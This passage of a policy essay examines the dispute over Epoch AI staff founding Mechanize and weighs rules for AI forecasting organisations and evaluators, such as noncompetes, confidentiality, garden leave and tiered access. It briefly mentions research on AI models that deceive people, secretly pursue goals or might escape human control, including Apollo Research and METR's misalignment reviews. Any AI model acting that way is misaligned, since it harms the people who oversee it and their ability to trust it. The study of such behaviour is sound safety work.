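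A second dispute was about whether the founders had any duty to hold back. Leong's supporters pointed out that many professions restrict what people may do with knowledge they gain at work. Their opponents replied that doctors and lawyers accept such rules before they start, while nobody had shown that the founders had agreed to any. One person answered that professional codes form when somebody does something and others decide there should be a rule against it. That may be a good reason to have a rule in future, but it doesn't mean the founders broke one.

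The most difficult objection for Leong was about people who leave AI companies because they think the companies are unsafe. If nobody may use what they learned in a job against the interests of those who shared it, former OpenAI employees couldn't use their experience to criticise OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He now leads the AI Futures Project, whose best-known scenario ends badly in one version because a leading AI company moves too fast. When pressed on what the Mechanize founders had misused, Leong answered that they were recklessly accelerating AI. His questioner replied that he should have said so at the start, because that meant his real complaint wasn't about trust and free exchange.

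A rule could treat both sides alike, for example by covering only confidential information and making an exception for warning the public about danger. Kokotajlo could do most of his work under such a rule, but the Mechanize founders probably could too, since nobody has produced evidence that they used confidential information.

Some critics objected more to Epoch AI's choice of projects than to its choice of staff. They thought it should have avoided work such as testing how well AI can use a computer, and shouldn't have given Besiroglu the power to steer it towards such projects. Besiroglu had been associate director since the organisation was announced, so a stricter promotion policy would have come too late. The criticism of the projects is stronger, because a published benchmark that shows developers what to improve has much the same effect whoever built it, and whether or not they later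 leave.

Others thought that donors and onlookers had misunderstood Epoch AI. It had raised money and recruited staff from among people who worry about AI, and one participant said Open Philanthropy had granted it about $9 million. But Barnett and some of his colleagues had publicly doubted the usual arguments for AI risk for years. A donor who wanted staff to share its fears could have asked about their views or set conditions on its grants.

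The timing makes this harder to judge, because in February 2023 Epoch AI was raising money to last until September 2025, and people can honestly change their minds in that time. One commenter asked whether an organisation whose views have shifted should offer to return what it hasn't spent. This seems fair when donors gave for a purpose that the organisation no longer serves. The argument applies less to Epoch AI, because it kept producing the data and forecasts that its donors had paid for.

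### Barnett's defence and Sevilla's neutrality

After a prominent effective altruist publicly called Barnett a "sellout and traitor", he replied that he had never taken money meant for slowing AI down and used it to speed AI up. He said Mechanize was a new company and none of its money came from the donations that had once paid him. As far as he knew, the grant behind his old job didn't mention slowing AI. He thought it absurd that a past donor's opinions should bind a former employee forever. He also said that Mechanize did not plan on "meaningfully making use of" benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs.

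One critic thought Barnett had probably broken no norm, but still found parts of this defence too broad. A duty to former backers could last for a limited time, just as governments often bar departing officials from certain jobs for a while, partly to avoid the appearance of impropriety. The critic imagined an environmental group that spends years training a young lawyer, who then goes straight to a timber company for a lot of money. Many people would call that a betrayal even if no contract forbade it.

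The comparison works only if Epoch AI was like the environmental group. An organisation that is neutral about AI progress is more like a firm that publishes forest maps for both loggers and conservationists. People might be surprised if one of its surveyors joined a timber company, but it would be hard to say whom the surveyor had betrayed.

Whether Epoch AI was neutral in this way depends partly on the period in question. Sevilla wrote during the dispute that its staff held a range of views and that his own had changed. He had started Epoch AI to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and the evidence had made him more skeptical of the risks. He now favoured faster development on balance, so that people could benefit sooner, and openly said that he was thinking of his relatives' health. He said he wouldn't accept a 100-year delay to reduce the chance that AI is ultimately bad for the world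 from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then, but he would seriously consider it if it reduced the risk a hundredfold.

Sevilla distinguished these personal opinions from Epoch AI's position. His fuller statement of its neutrality appeared only after the founders had left, so new donors can learn from it what to expect, but it is weak evidence of what earlier donors understood. A stronger point in his favour is that two well-known warnings of very rapid AI progress, *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, relied heavily on Epoch AI's work even though he disagreed with both. People who reject a director's opinions are unlikely to use his organisation's data if they think he has let those opinions distort it.

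### What the founders could have taken

Epoch AI wished Mechanize's founders well, so any leak of knowledge would have to be against the wishes of Epoch's funders. The argument also depends on what the founders knew that they could not have learned elsewhere.

Everyone already had access to Epoch AI's published data, and its private data is an unlikely source of leakage. OpenAI owned the 300 FrontierMath problems it had commissioned, so Mechanize couldn't have sold them without permission. Mathematics problems are also of limited use for teaching an AI agent to debug software. When Mechanize launched, one observer wondered whether it would have to pay Epoch AI to use its benchmarks, but there is no public evidence that it licensed or reused any of them. Barnett's denial is consistent with this, although, as Leong noticed, the word "meaningfully" qualifies it.

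The founders' main strategic idea was public too. In March 2025 Erdil and Barnett argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that most of AI's value would come from broad automation, not from research and development. Barnett described the same bet when he announced the company a month later. The growing importance of reinforcement learning was also public knowledge. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper explaining how it had used reinforcement learning to train a similar model. A competitor could therefore have worked out that developers would want more RL environments, but would not have known which ones the founders privately thought were worth building first.

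The case for leakage is strongest for practical know-how. All three of Mechanize's founders co-wrote the FrontierMath paper, and the project gave Epoch AI experience in commissioning hard problems, checking answers automatically and stopping models from guessing their way to a good score. A company that sells RL environments needs all of these skills. Besiroglu had also dealt with OpenAI as a customer. Barnett's denial covers only benchmarks, datasets and tools, not skills or experience.

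Even so, the founders might have learned much of this craft in another job. The study of disk-drive makers suggested that founders gain more from working in an industry than from working for a particular firm. Mechanize sells software tasks, which need different expertise from mathematics problems, and most of its 35 or so staff had never worked at Epoch AI. If Epoch AI had refused to hire the three founders, they might have started a similar company somewhat later, or somebody else might have.

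Mechanize's founders probably also gained a reputation from their time at Epoch AI. By 2025 AI companies, investors and podcast hosts knew who they were, largely because of work that donors had funded. This reputation may have been worth more to the new company than any piece of information, but a confidentiality agreement couldn't have prevented the founders from using it, because a reputation isn't knowledge.

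### Two other departures

Marius Hobbhahn, who had studied trends in chip performance with Besiroglu at Epoch AI, also left to co-found a new organisation. Apollo Research, started in 2023, tests whether AI models deceive people or secretly pursue goals of their own. Hobbhahn presumably took skills, contacts and strategic knowledge with him, as the Mechanize founders did, but his departure caused no similar outcry.

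The obvious difference is how Hobbhahn used what he had learned. People who fear AI had reason to welcome Apollo and dislike Mechanize, but a neutral employer has no such reason, and a rule requiring former staff to ask permission before using what they had learned would have applied to Hobbhahn too. The effects of the two departures also overlap somewhat, because an AI company that learns from Apollo how its model deceives people may be able to make the model more reliable and sell more of it.

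OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a document about preparing for advanced AI with outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a long forecasting essay in which he argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that American AI companies were guarding their secrets badly. He wrote that it drew on public information, his own ideas, and "general field-knowledge, or SF-gossip". He then started an investment fund, which managed more than $1.5 billion by mid-2025. Friedman and Collison backed both the fund and Mechanize.

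Aschenbrenner takes the dangers of AI seriously, so an employer that rejected people for being skeptical about AI risk would have hired him. But he has made a business out of his understanding of AI progress. His effect on the speed of that progress is uncertain, because buying existing shares gives a company no money directly but can make it easier for the company to raise more. His case is a reason to doubt that someone's opinion of AI risk reliably predicts what they will do with their knowledge.

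### How the predictions turned out

The argument for hiring skeptics is that they improve forecasts. The Mechanize founders had made enough dated predictions to test part of this claim. They doubted that AI was dangerous, but they also doubted that it would advance quickly, which one might not expect of people who founded a company to speed it up. Erdil in particular expected full automation of work to take decades.

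In April 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu publicly offered to bet people who thought human-level AI was near that few of the milestones on a list would be reached before 2026. The list included a score of 90% on the MATH benchmark and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Barnett had underestimated the pace of progress, but his prediction was specific enough to test. He conceded in March 2023, almost three years early, because new evidence had convinced him that he would lose. AI models passed 90% on MATH in 2024 and reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

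Besiroglu and Hobbhahn were also part of an Epoch AI team that predicted in 2022 that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 Epoch AI predicted that public human text would run out between 2026 and 2032. AI progress continued after the first forecast, partly because developers also improved their models by training them in the kind of RL environment that Mechanize later sold.

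A written discussion from November 2023 allows a direct comparison between Erdil and people who expected faster progress. Erdil, Kokotajlo (then still at OpenAI) and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy each estimated how long it would take before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. AI had not reached that point three years later. If each forecaster had expected the same chance of success every year, their medians would imply these probabilities of such an outcome:

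| Forecaster | Median estimate | Chance of no such AI after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 59% |
| Cotra | 13 years | 85% |
| Erdil | 40 years | 95% |

On this simple assumption, the absence of such AI favours Erdil over Kokotajlo by a ratio of only 1.6 to 1. The real ratio is probably closer to 1, because Kokotajlo thought such AI was more likely to arrive in the fourth year than in the first. Erdil's later estimates are stronger evidence, and they favour Kokotajlo. By the spring of 2025, less than a year and a half after the earlier discussion, Erdil had moved his forecast for AI that can do remote work from about 2063 to about 2045.

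Kokotajlo's side has also done fairly well on nearer dates. *AI 2027*, which he and his colleagues published in April 2025, predicted that AI would speed up a leading company's algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate includes every cause of faster improvement, so it isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that the scenario was not wildly wrong. The scenario's boldest prediction for AI research, that an AI would outperform the best human programmers at everything in March 2027, cannot be checked yet.

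Other people who worry about AI have predicted faster progress than occurred. In March 2025 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. A defender of Epoch AI's hiring in the Mechanize debate replied that this would soon prove false. The prediction did prove false for the software industry as a whole, though coding agents have improved greatly since then.

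The people who expected fast progress have therefore been closer to the truth so far, despite getting some dates wrong. But a forecaster can be less accurate than others and still improve an average. The geometric mean of Kokotajlo's 4 years and Erdil's 40 is about 13, the same as Cotra's estimate, and nobody yet knows which of the three was closest. Whether Erdil improved Epoch AI's forecasts depends on how his errors compared with his colleagues'. To find out, one would need dated forecasts from all the staff, made before they discussed the question with each other.

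Some of the founders' most useful work at Epoch AI had little to do with their opinions about AI's future. In 2024 all three, with a colleague, reanalysed an influential DeepMind paper on how large a model to build and how much data to train it on for a given amount of computation. They found that some of the paper's estimates didn't fit its own data, and one of the DeepMind researchers traced the problem to a mistake in the original analysis. An employer that had rejected them for their views on AI risk would have lost this work too.

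## Rules for people: hiring, promotion and departure

The bluntest way for an AI forecasting organisation to prevent another Mechanize is to stop hiring people who doubt that AI is dangerous. The organisation could instead hire them but restrict what they lead or what they do after they leave. Other professions have tried most of these rules, though usually to protect clients or profits rather than to slow a technology down.

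### Screening by belief

In this invented example, an organisation has 100 staff, 20 of whom are skeptics about AI risk. Of the skeptics, 12% would leave for capability work, compared with 3% of the other staff.

| | Staff | Would leave for capability work | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics about AI risk | 20 | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 2.4 | 77.6 |
| Total | 100 | 4.8 | 95.2 |

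If the organisation had hired none of the skeptics, it would have halved departures for capability work, from 4.8 to 2.4. It would also have turned away 17.6 people who would never have left for that work, about seven for each departure prevented.

Even that is too favourable, because the organisation would presumably fill the 20 empty places. If the replacements leave at the same 3% rate as other non-skeptics, departures fall only to 3.0, and the organisation turns away almost ten harmless skeptics for each departure it prevents. It also loses any accuracy those skeptics would have added to its forecasts.

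Nobody knows the real departure rates. Four people left Epoch AI for Mechanize, but they left together, so their departures are closer to one decision than to four independent decisions.

Screening by belief also rewards lying. An applicant who plans to learn the trade and then start a company can pretend to worry about AI, while an honest skeptic gets rejected. And screening at hiring can't identify people who will change their minds later, as Epoch AI's director did.

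The policy might also be illegal in Britain. In 2009 Tim Nicholson, the former head of sustainability at a property company, persuaded an appeal tribunal that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify for the same protection from discrimination as a religion. A rejected applicant could try the same argument about AI. It might fail, because the tribunal excluded opinions based on current evidence, and many people's views of AI risk are probably opinions of that kind.

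### Screening by conduct

Instead of screening by belief, an employer can ask all applicants what they plan to do next and what they would consider a misuse of the job, and have them agree to some limits before they start. Suppose this identifies half of the 4.8 people in the example who would leave for capability work, and wrongly turns away 5% of the other 95.2. Departures again fall to 2.4 before the organisation hires replacements, but it turns away only 4.8 harmless people instead of 17.6. This method would do worse than screening by belief only if it rejected more than 18% of the harmless applicants.

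Catching half is optimistic, though. In 2000 Rodger Griffeth and two colleagues combined many studies of staff turnover and found a correlation of only about 0.4 between employees' intention to quit and whether they did. Unlike those employees, who had little reason to hide their plans from researchers, job applicants have strong reasons to hide theirs, and many won't have any plans yet.

Some participants in the debate over Mechanize objected that agreed limits also select for conformity, because any norm strong enough to stop someone would also put off anyone who disagrees with it. Someone who thinks faster AI will save lives has no reason to promise never to work on it. If 12 of the 20 skeptics in the example refused to sign and everyone else agreed, the organisation would lose most of its skeptics even though it hadn't asked about their beliefs.

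The objection holds for broad promises but is much weaker against narrow ones. A skeptic about AI risk can easily agree not to copy unpublished test questions, to tell the employer about job talks with a company they are evaluating, and not to recruit colleagues for a start-up while still employed. Most people who fear AI would also think these limits fair. An employer can check whether its limits act as a hidden test of belief by asking people who turn down a job for their reasons and their views on AI.

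### Who leads projects

A project leader chooses what to build and deals with clients, and so picks up more strategic knowledge than a colleague who only submits forecasts. An organisation could therefore employ skeptics about AI risk but keep them from leading its most sensitive projects.

Finance has rules that apply to people because of their role, whatever they believe. American regulations forbid analysts who help decide a credit rating from negotiating the fee for it. The partner in charge of auditing a listed American company must hand over to someone else after five years. An AI forecasting organisation could similarly rotate the person who deals with each AI company, or require a longer notice period from anyone who takes on that job.

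Barring skeptics from leadership would be a milder form of screening by belief, but it would still cause problems. Staff who can't be promoted have a reason to leave, and if they do, they will take what they have learned with them. Skeptics would also have less say in what the organisation publishes, so it may lose much of the accuracy it hired them for. The rule would do little to contain craft knowledge, because people learn to write good tests by writing them, whoever is in charge.

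### Professional codes

Members of some professions accept lasting duties before they start work. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, lawyers may not use a former client's confidential information against that client unless it has become generally known. But under the same rules, law firms may not stop departing lawyers from practising elsewhere, partly so that clients can choose their lawyers.

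AI forecasters could write a similar code. It would at least make clear before any dispute what people had promised, which nobody could establish in the dispute over Mechanize.

Enforcing a code would be harder. AI forecasters don't need a licence that they could lose for breaking the rules, as lawyers do, so they would risk only a bad reputation among people who care about the code. Public criticism did not stop Mechanize from raising money or making a deal with Google. A code would therefore mostly restrain people who want to keep working with those who wrote it.

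### Noncompetes

California won't enforce a noncompete, the obvious contract for stopping an employee from founding a company like Mechanize. METR has its office in Berkeley, and several leading AI companies are nearby. California's *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) makes noncompetes in employment contracts void "no matter how narrowly tailored". *Business and Professions Code § 16600.5* (2023) applies this rule regardless of where or when the employee signed.

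Outside California, a noncompete that no court would enforce can frighten people into obeying it. In a British survey, about half of respondents thought their employer would probably enforce a noncompete. Californian employers can't safely rely on that fear, because the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 16600.1* (2023) makes it unlawful even to include the clause in a contract.

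If an evaluator instead had AI companies promise not to hire its staff, a Californian court would quite likely void that agreement too, because section 16600 also covers contracts that the restrained person never signed.

The United States has no general federal ban on noncompetes. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule against nearly all of them. A Texas court blocked the rule before it took effect, and the FTC abandoned its appeal in September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Steps Up Targeted Enforcement Against Employee Noncompetes*. The rule formally ended on 12 February 2026 with the FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026).

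The FTC now pursues individual employers whose noncompetes it considers unreasonable. One was a pet cremation business that had restricted nearly 1,800 people, from executives to hourly workers. Another was Rollins, a pest-control company with more than 18,000 staff, most of whom had agreed not to work for a competitor within 75 miles for two years. According to Morrison Foerster, the FTC objected that Rollins restricted everybody, including technicians who saw no proprietary information.

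An evaluator that restricted only the few people who see AI companies' secrets would have a better defence. The FTC also has little power over genuine nonprofits, so state law matters more for most AI forecasting organisations.

British law on noncompetes is about to change, but for now a noncompete is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have one, typically lasting around six months. Its options include a complete ban, a time limit, and a ban for people below a certain salary. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, prefers a ban for lower earners and a time limit for everyone else, which might leave well-paid AI researchers bound by noncompetes.

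Andy Burnham, the prime minister, announced in October 2026 that the government would legislate against noncompetes. AI start-ups had been pressing for this. Сизов (2026) reports in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* that a company founded by former Google DeepMind staff had published an open letter, signed by 20 founders, against noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave. Ward-Brennan (2026) writes in *Consultancies vulnerable as government plots non-compete axe* that the government confirmed the plan in its Budget and will publish the details early in 2027.

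Even where noncompetes remain legal, an AI forecasting organisation may struggle to enforce one. Courts generally ask what legitimate interest the employer is protecting, such as trade secrets or relationships with customers. A nonprofit loses little business to a company like Mechanize, and courts don't normally protect an employer's wish to slow AI down.

The Michigan study found that even enforceable noncompetes don't stop most job moves. The best argument for them may be that they make employers more willing to share knowledge with staff. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 study in which moving from no enforcement to average enforcement was associated with 14% more training in new skills. An evaluator that trusted its staff to stay might teach them more, which would improve its work but also give them more knowledge to take with them when they left.

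### Confidentiality and trade secrets

A confidentiality agreement restricts what people can share but leaves them free to choose their jobs. American trade-secret law supports such agreements by letting owners sue over information that is valuable because it is secret, if they took reasonable steps to protect it. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can't keep people out of a job merely because of what they know, and needs evidence that they threaten to misuse it.

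The English Court of Appeal drew a similar line in 1986. Faccenda Chicken's sales manager had left to set up a rival business in the same area, and he knew the company's customers, routes and prices. The court ruled that he could use this knowledge, because the duty to protect an employer's information narrows after someone leaves and then covers only trade secrets or something equally confidential. A former evaluator's sense of which AI companies want which tests looks a lot like the sales manager's knowledge.

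Courts may refuse to enforce confidentiality agreements that are broad enough to cover strategic knowledge. TGS Management, a trading firm in California, defined confidential information so widely that a former employee could hardly have worked in his field again. In 2020 a state appeal court refused to enforce those terms because they amounted to a noncompete. An AI forecasting organisation that tried to protect "all knowledge of AI bottlenecks" would have the same problem. A list of specific secrets, each with a date when the duty of confidentiality ends, would be easier to defend and to obey.

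Contract terms that bind people after they leave can also silence warnings. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind staff are challenging a clause that forbids them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. They fear it could stop them from raising concerns about AI safety. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google says it doesn't apply the clause to former employees and has already changed new employees' contracts. But staff with the old contracts still have the clause and would have to trust Google not to use it.

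British and American law both protect some whistleblowers whatever their contracts say. American trade-secret law protects confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to officials or a lawyer, so it wouldn't cover a public warning about an AI model that is dangerous but legal. An AI forecasting organisation that wants to let staff give such warnings needs to write an exception into their contracts.

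### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period limits what people can do for a fixed time after they leave a post. Senior American officials generally may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Former officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they handled themselves. Most can still take a new job and advise their employer privately. The rules limit personal influence more than the use of knowledge, so copying them would do little to stop information leaking from an AI forecasting organisation.

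Under the American rule for auditors, if a company hires someone from its audit team as chief executive or in a top finance job, the audit firm generally can't audit that company until a year has passed. The person is free to take the job, but the burden falls on the company, which may have to find a new audit firm and so has a reason to delay the hire.

An evaluator could adopt this rule without adding anything to its employees' contracts. METR, for example, could refuse to test a company's models for a year after the company hired a member of the team that had tested them. However, very few groups can test the most advanced AI models, whereas a large company can choose from several audit firms. The public might lose its only independent report, and a company that disliked METR's findings could block further tests by hiring one of METR's researchers. A better version would let the evaluator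 continue testing with staff who had never worked with the person who left.

A long cooling-off period may also weaken a useful incentive, since the hope of a better job can make evaluators more accurate.

### Look-back reviews

Since 2010, American law has required credit-rating agencies to check whether their analysts favoured companies that later hired them. When an analyst joins a company after helping to rate it, the agency must review the ratings the analyst worked on in the previous year. If a conflict of interest influenced a rating, the agency must correct it. Agencies must also report many such job moves to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them.

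This would be one of the easiest rules for an AI evaluator to copy, because it doesn't restrict anyone's career and requires no work until someone leaves. If a METR researcher joined Anthropic, a colleague could review the borderline judgments the researcher made about Anthropic's models in their last year at METR, such as whether to dismiss a worrying test result as a fluke, and publish a correction if necessary.

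The review only works if the evidence is still available. An evaluator may lose access to a model or to confidential documents when a project ends, so it would need to negotiate the right to keep or regain access. The review protects the accuracy of published work, but it can't stop the leaver from sharing what they have learned.

### Paid notice

During paid notice, often called garden leave, people who have resigned stay on the payroll for some weeks or months but do no work and see no new information, so the confidential information they hold is less current by the time they leave. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year on full pay.

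Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects British employers to rely more on garden leave in place of noncompetes, although the government also wants to restrict long notice periods. France, Germany and Italy require employers to pay people while a noncompete restricts them, and the German minimum is half of their previous pay.

Payment makes the rule fairer and discourages employers from applying it to everyone. The rule would be harder to rely on in California, where most employees can quit without notice and a contract restricting this might count as a noncompete.

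How much paid notice helps depends on what the departing employee knows. Three months might be long enough to protect an unreleased model's test scores, but it would do almost nothing to protect knowledge of how to build tests.

### Charging for reused work

An organisation could let people use its work after they leave but charge them for it. Universities already do this. Stanford owned the patent on the method for ranking web pages that Google's founders developed there. It licensed the patent to their company for about 1.8 million shares, which it later sold for $336 million.

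Charging works for things an employer owns, such as code, datasets and unpublished questions, but not for skills. A founder who knows how to write good tests can usually start from scratch instead of paying.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) bans most contract terms that make workers owe money when they quit, including retraining fees and what Morgan Lewis' *California bans stay or pay employment clauses* (2025) calls "quit fees". The ban applies to contracts signed since the start of 2026. Charging former employees the same licence fee for a dataset as anyone else should be safer, because the fee depends on using the data and not on leaving the job.

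Someone who thinks capability work is harmful will find payment a poor remedy, because the harm still happens and the organisation now profits from it. For a neutral organisation, payment may be quite a good remedy, because donors get something back from work they paid for. If the organisation also forecasts the success of AI companies, it should take a fixed fee rather than shares.

### Grant conditions

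Funders can set rules before they pay. A grant agreement could require an AI forecasting organisation to disclose its contracts with AI companies, publish its policy on departing staff, or ask permission before it licenses benchmarks for training. A funder can also pay in yearly instalments and stop if the organisation breaks the agreement.

A grant agreement binds only the organisation that signs it, so a funder who wants to restrict employees has to make the organisation put the restriction in their contracts, where it is subject to the same legal limits as any other noncompete or exit fee. A funder who stops the next instalment because someone left also punishes the people who stayed. If the organisation has no lawful way to prevent departures, the threat of losing funding only encourages it to screen applicants by belief.

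Funders' conditions may also damage the forecasts' credibility. An organisation that depends on one donor and promises to employ only people who share that donor's fears will find it hard to persuade anyone else that its estimates are independent. Conditions about conduct carry less of this risk, especially if the funder also promises not to see or influence forecasts before publication.

Such conditions would at least prevent arguments like the one over what Epoch AI owed its donors. A donor who wants their money to serve a particular purpose should put that purpose in writing, so that an organisation that doesn't share it can refuse the money.

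### A break-even rule for hiring

All of these rules try to reduce the harm from departures, but an employer still has to decide whether a particular skeptic is worth hiring. On the simplest view, the answer is yes if

V > Δp × H × s

V is the value of the accuracy the skeptic adds. Δp is the added chance of a harmful departure, compared with hiring someone else. H is the harm such a departure does, in the same units as V, and s is the share of that harm that would not have happened anyway.

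In the invented example, a skeptic about AI risk has a 12% chance of leaving for capability work and another recruit has a 3% chance, so Δp is 0.09. Suppose that a departure does $10 million of harm and that 20% of that harm (s) would not have happened without the job at the forecasting organisation. The right-hand side is then 0.09 × $10 million × 0.2 = $180,000. If the skeptic's contribution to accuracy is worth $250,000, the organisation should hire them unless s is above about 28%.

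The last term, s, is small if a founder could have learned the same craft elsewhere, or if someone else would soon have started a similar company. It is larger for an evaluator's confidential knowledge of several competing AI companies, because few other jobs provide that knowledge. METR therefore has more reason to be careful than an organisation that works from public data.

People who disagree about AI risk will put very different values on H. With the other numbers unchanged:

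| View of one departure for capability work | H | Right-hand side | Hire a skeptic who adds $250,000 of accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very harmful | $50 million | $900,000 | No |
| Somewhat harmful | $10 million | $180,000 | Yes |
| Neither good nor bad | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Beneficial | −$10 million | −$180,000 | Yes |

The employer described in the last row would hire the skeptic even if the skeptic made the forecasts slightly worse. They might also hesitate to hire people who fear AI. Suppose that 12% of worried staff, but only 3% of skeptics, would leave to campaign for limits on AI. If each campaigner delays benefits worth $50 million and s is again 20%, then under the formula this employer should not hire a worried person who adds accuracy worth $250,000. Employers with opposing views of AI can therefore use the same formula and each exclude the people the other wants to hire.

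The same approach can help show whether a precaution is worth its cost. Three months of paid notice on a salary of $240,000 costs $60,000. Suppose it prevents a tenth of the harm when someone leaves for capability work. With H at $10 million and s at 20%, it saves $200,000 per such departure. If the organisation pays every leaver and one in ten goes to do capability work, the average saving is $20,000 per leaver, which is less than the notice costs. If it pays only people who have recently seen AI companies' secrets, and half of them go to do capability work, the average saving is $100,000 and the rule is worth having.

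An organisation can't choose between the rows of the table and stay neutral, but it can still count a broken promise as harmful. If a former employee reveals an AI company's secrets, other companies may stop sharing theirs with the organisation, and its work will suffer. It therefore has a reason to enforce confidentiality regardless of anyone's view of AI risk, but this isn't a reason to stop people from taking lawful jobs in capability work.

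## Rules for information and projects

An AI forecasting organisation can limit the private information that departing staff take with them. It can publish its findings so that insiders have no private advantage, share secrets with only a few people, or turn down work that would mostly help companies train AI models. None of these rules requires it to ask applicants what they believe about AI risk, but some of the rules make it harder for sceptics on the staff to spot mistakes.

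### Publishing by default

Epoch AI prioritises projects with public results when choosing partners and treats secret work, such as advice to governments on sensitive topics, as an exception. It wrote short private reports on AI models of biological sequences for Sentinel Bio, a funder concerned with pandemics, but released the data behind the reports.

An employee who leaves with an unpublished finding has an advantage only until the finding comes out. If an organisation published every finished result within 60 days, that advantage would last two months at most. An advantage from strategic knowledge would last longer, unless the organisation also published its rejected projects and failed ideas. The rule would barely affect an advantage from craft.

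Publishing a finding also gives it to every AI developer, whereas a staff member who leaves might take it to only one. Suppose a finding does one unit of harm for each developer that has it, and there are ten developers. If the organisation keeps the finding private and there is a 5% chance that a departing staff member takes it to one of them, the expected harm is 0.05. If the organisation publishes, the harm is 10, or 200 times as much. The real ratio is smaller for most of Epoch AI's work, because developers already know much of what it publishes. Even so, publishing by default is a much better policy for donors who object to insiders profiting from donor-funded work than for donors who object to faster AI.

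Publishing helps accuracy because outsiders can find mistakes, as readers did in the Forecasting Research Institute's report on LEAP, which the institute then corrected. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that people can't develop safety standards from experts' opaque judgments. But an organisation that promises to publish everything will see less confidential evidence, because companies won't share it on those terms.

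Evaluators can publish by default and still withhold a few dangerous details. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a Canadian proposal under which evaluators would explain a test's purpose and method but withhold biological or cyber datasets and ways to bypass a model's safeguards. The exception is meant to prevent misuse and contamination, so it wouldn't necessarily cover a harmless-looking coding benchmark that made good training material.

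### Tiered access

METR can't publish everything because its work depends on companies' secrets. Its levels of confidentiality let most staff work without seeing the most sensitive material. This limits how many people can leak a secret or use it in their next job, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice when a colleague has misread it.

The team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was equal to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A colleague with different assumptions is most useful when the evidence is this ambiguous. But if a fifth of a large staff doubt that AI will advance quickly, a randomly chosen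 team of three will include none of these skeptics about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). An organisation that uses tiered access should therefore give full access to at least one person who doubts the answer most of the staff expect.

Confidentiality terms also affect whether evaluators can publicly disagree with a company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. For its November assessment, METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them, which lets readers know how much they are taking on trust.

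METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the reviewers, who had read a private version of the company's report, disagreed with Anthropic on one important point: they thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

Tiered access does not stop attackers who bypass the staff. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is a more attractive target for them than one that works from public data. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and used a large number of credits. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information.

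### Outside panels

An organisation can also keep skeptics outside and show them evidence with the secrets removed. The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk worked without confidential evidence.

METR's work for Anthropic comes close to this arrangement. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single internal document, without the "employee-like access" that METR received later. The METR staff who reviewed the section on automated research had both the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, so they could judge whether the parts missing from the public version mattered. An AI forecasting organisation could combine these roles. Its outside skeptics would read a sanitised draft, and one person with full access would answer their questions and tell them whether the omitted evidence weakened their objections.

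Redaction can mislead a panel because companies don't remove information at random. Suppose an evaluator has six findings that suggest AI is speeding up a company's research and four that suggest it isn't. The company removes five of the six because they describe methods that competitors could copy. The panel now sees one finding in favour and four against. A skeptic about fast progress who reads the remaining evidence correctly will wrongly conclude that AI isn't speeding up the research.

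The person with full access could correct this by telling the panel how many findings were missing and which conclusion they supported. Even that would be an idea hazard, because it would confirm that the company had found methods that work. Panel members may also have jobs elsewhere in AI, so the organisation would need to ask whom else they advise.

An AI company can get a similar range of views by using several evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on companies to do this and to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from company staff's. Anthropic is already working with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

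However, several evaluators may share the same viewpoint. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's twelve member organisations belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement with many donors who worry about existential risk. A shared funder is a reason to check for shared errors, though it doesn't prove them. If five equally accurate evaluators have errors with a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as accurate as the average of 1.7 independent evaluators.

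### Turning down projects

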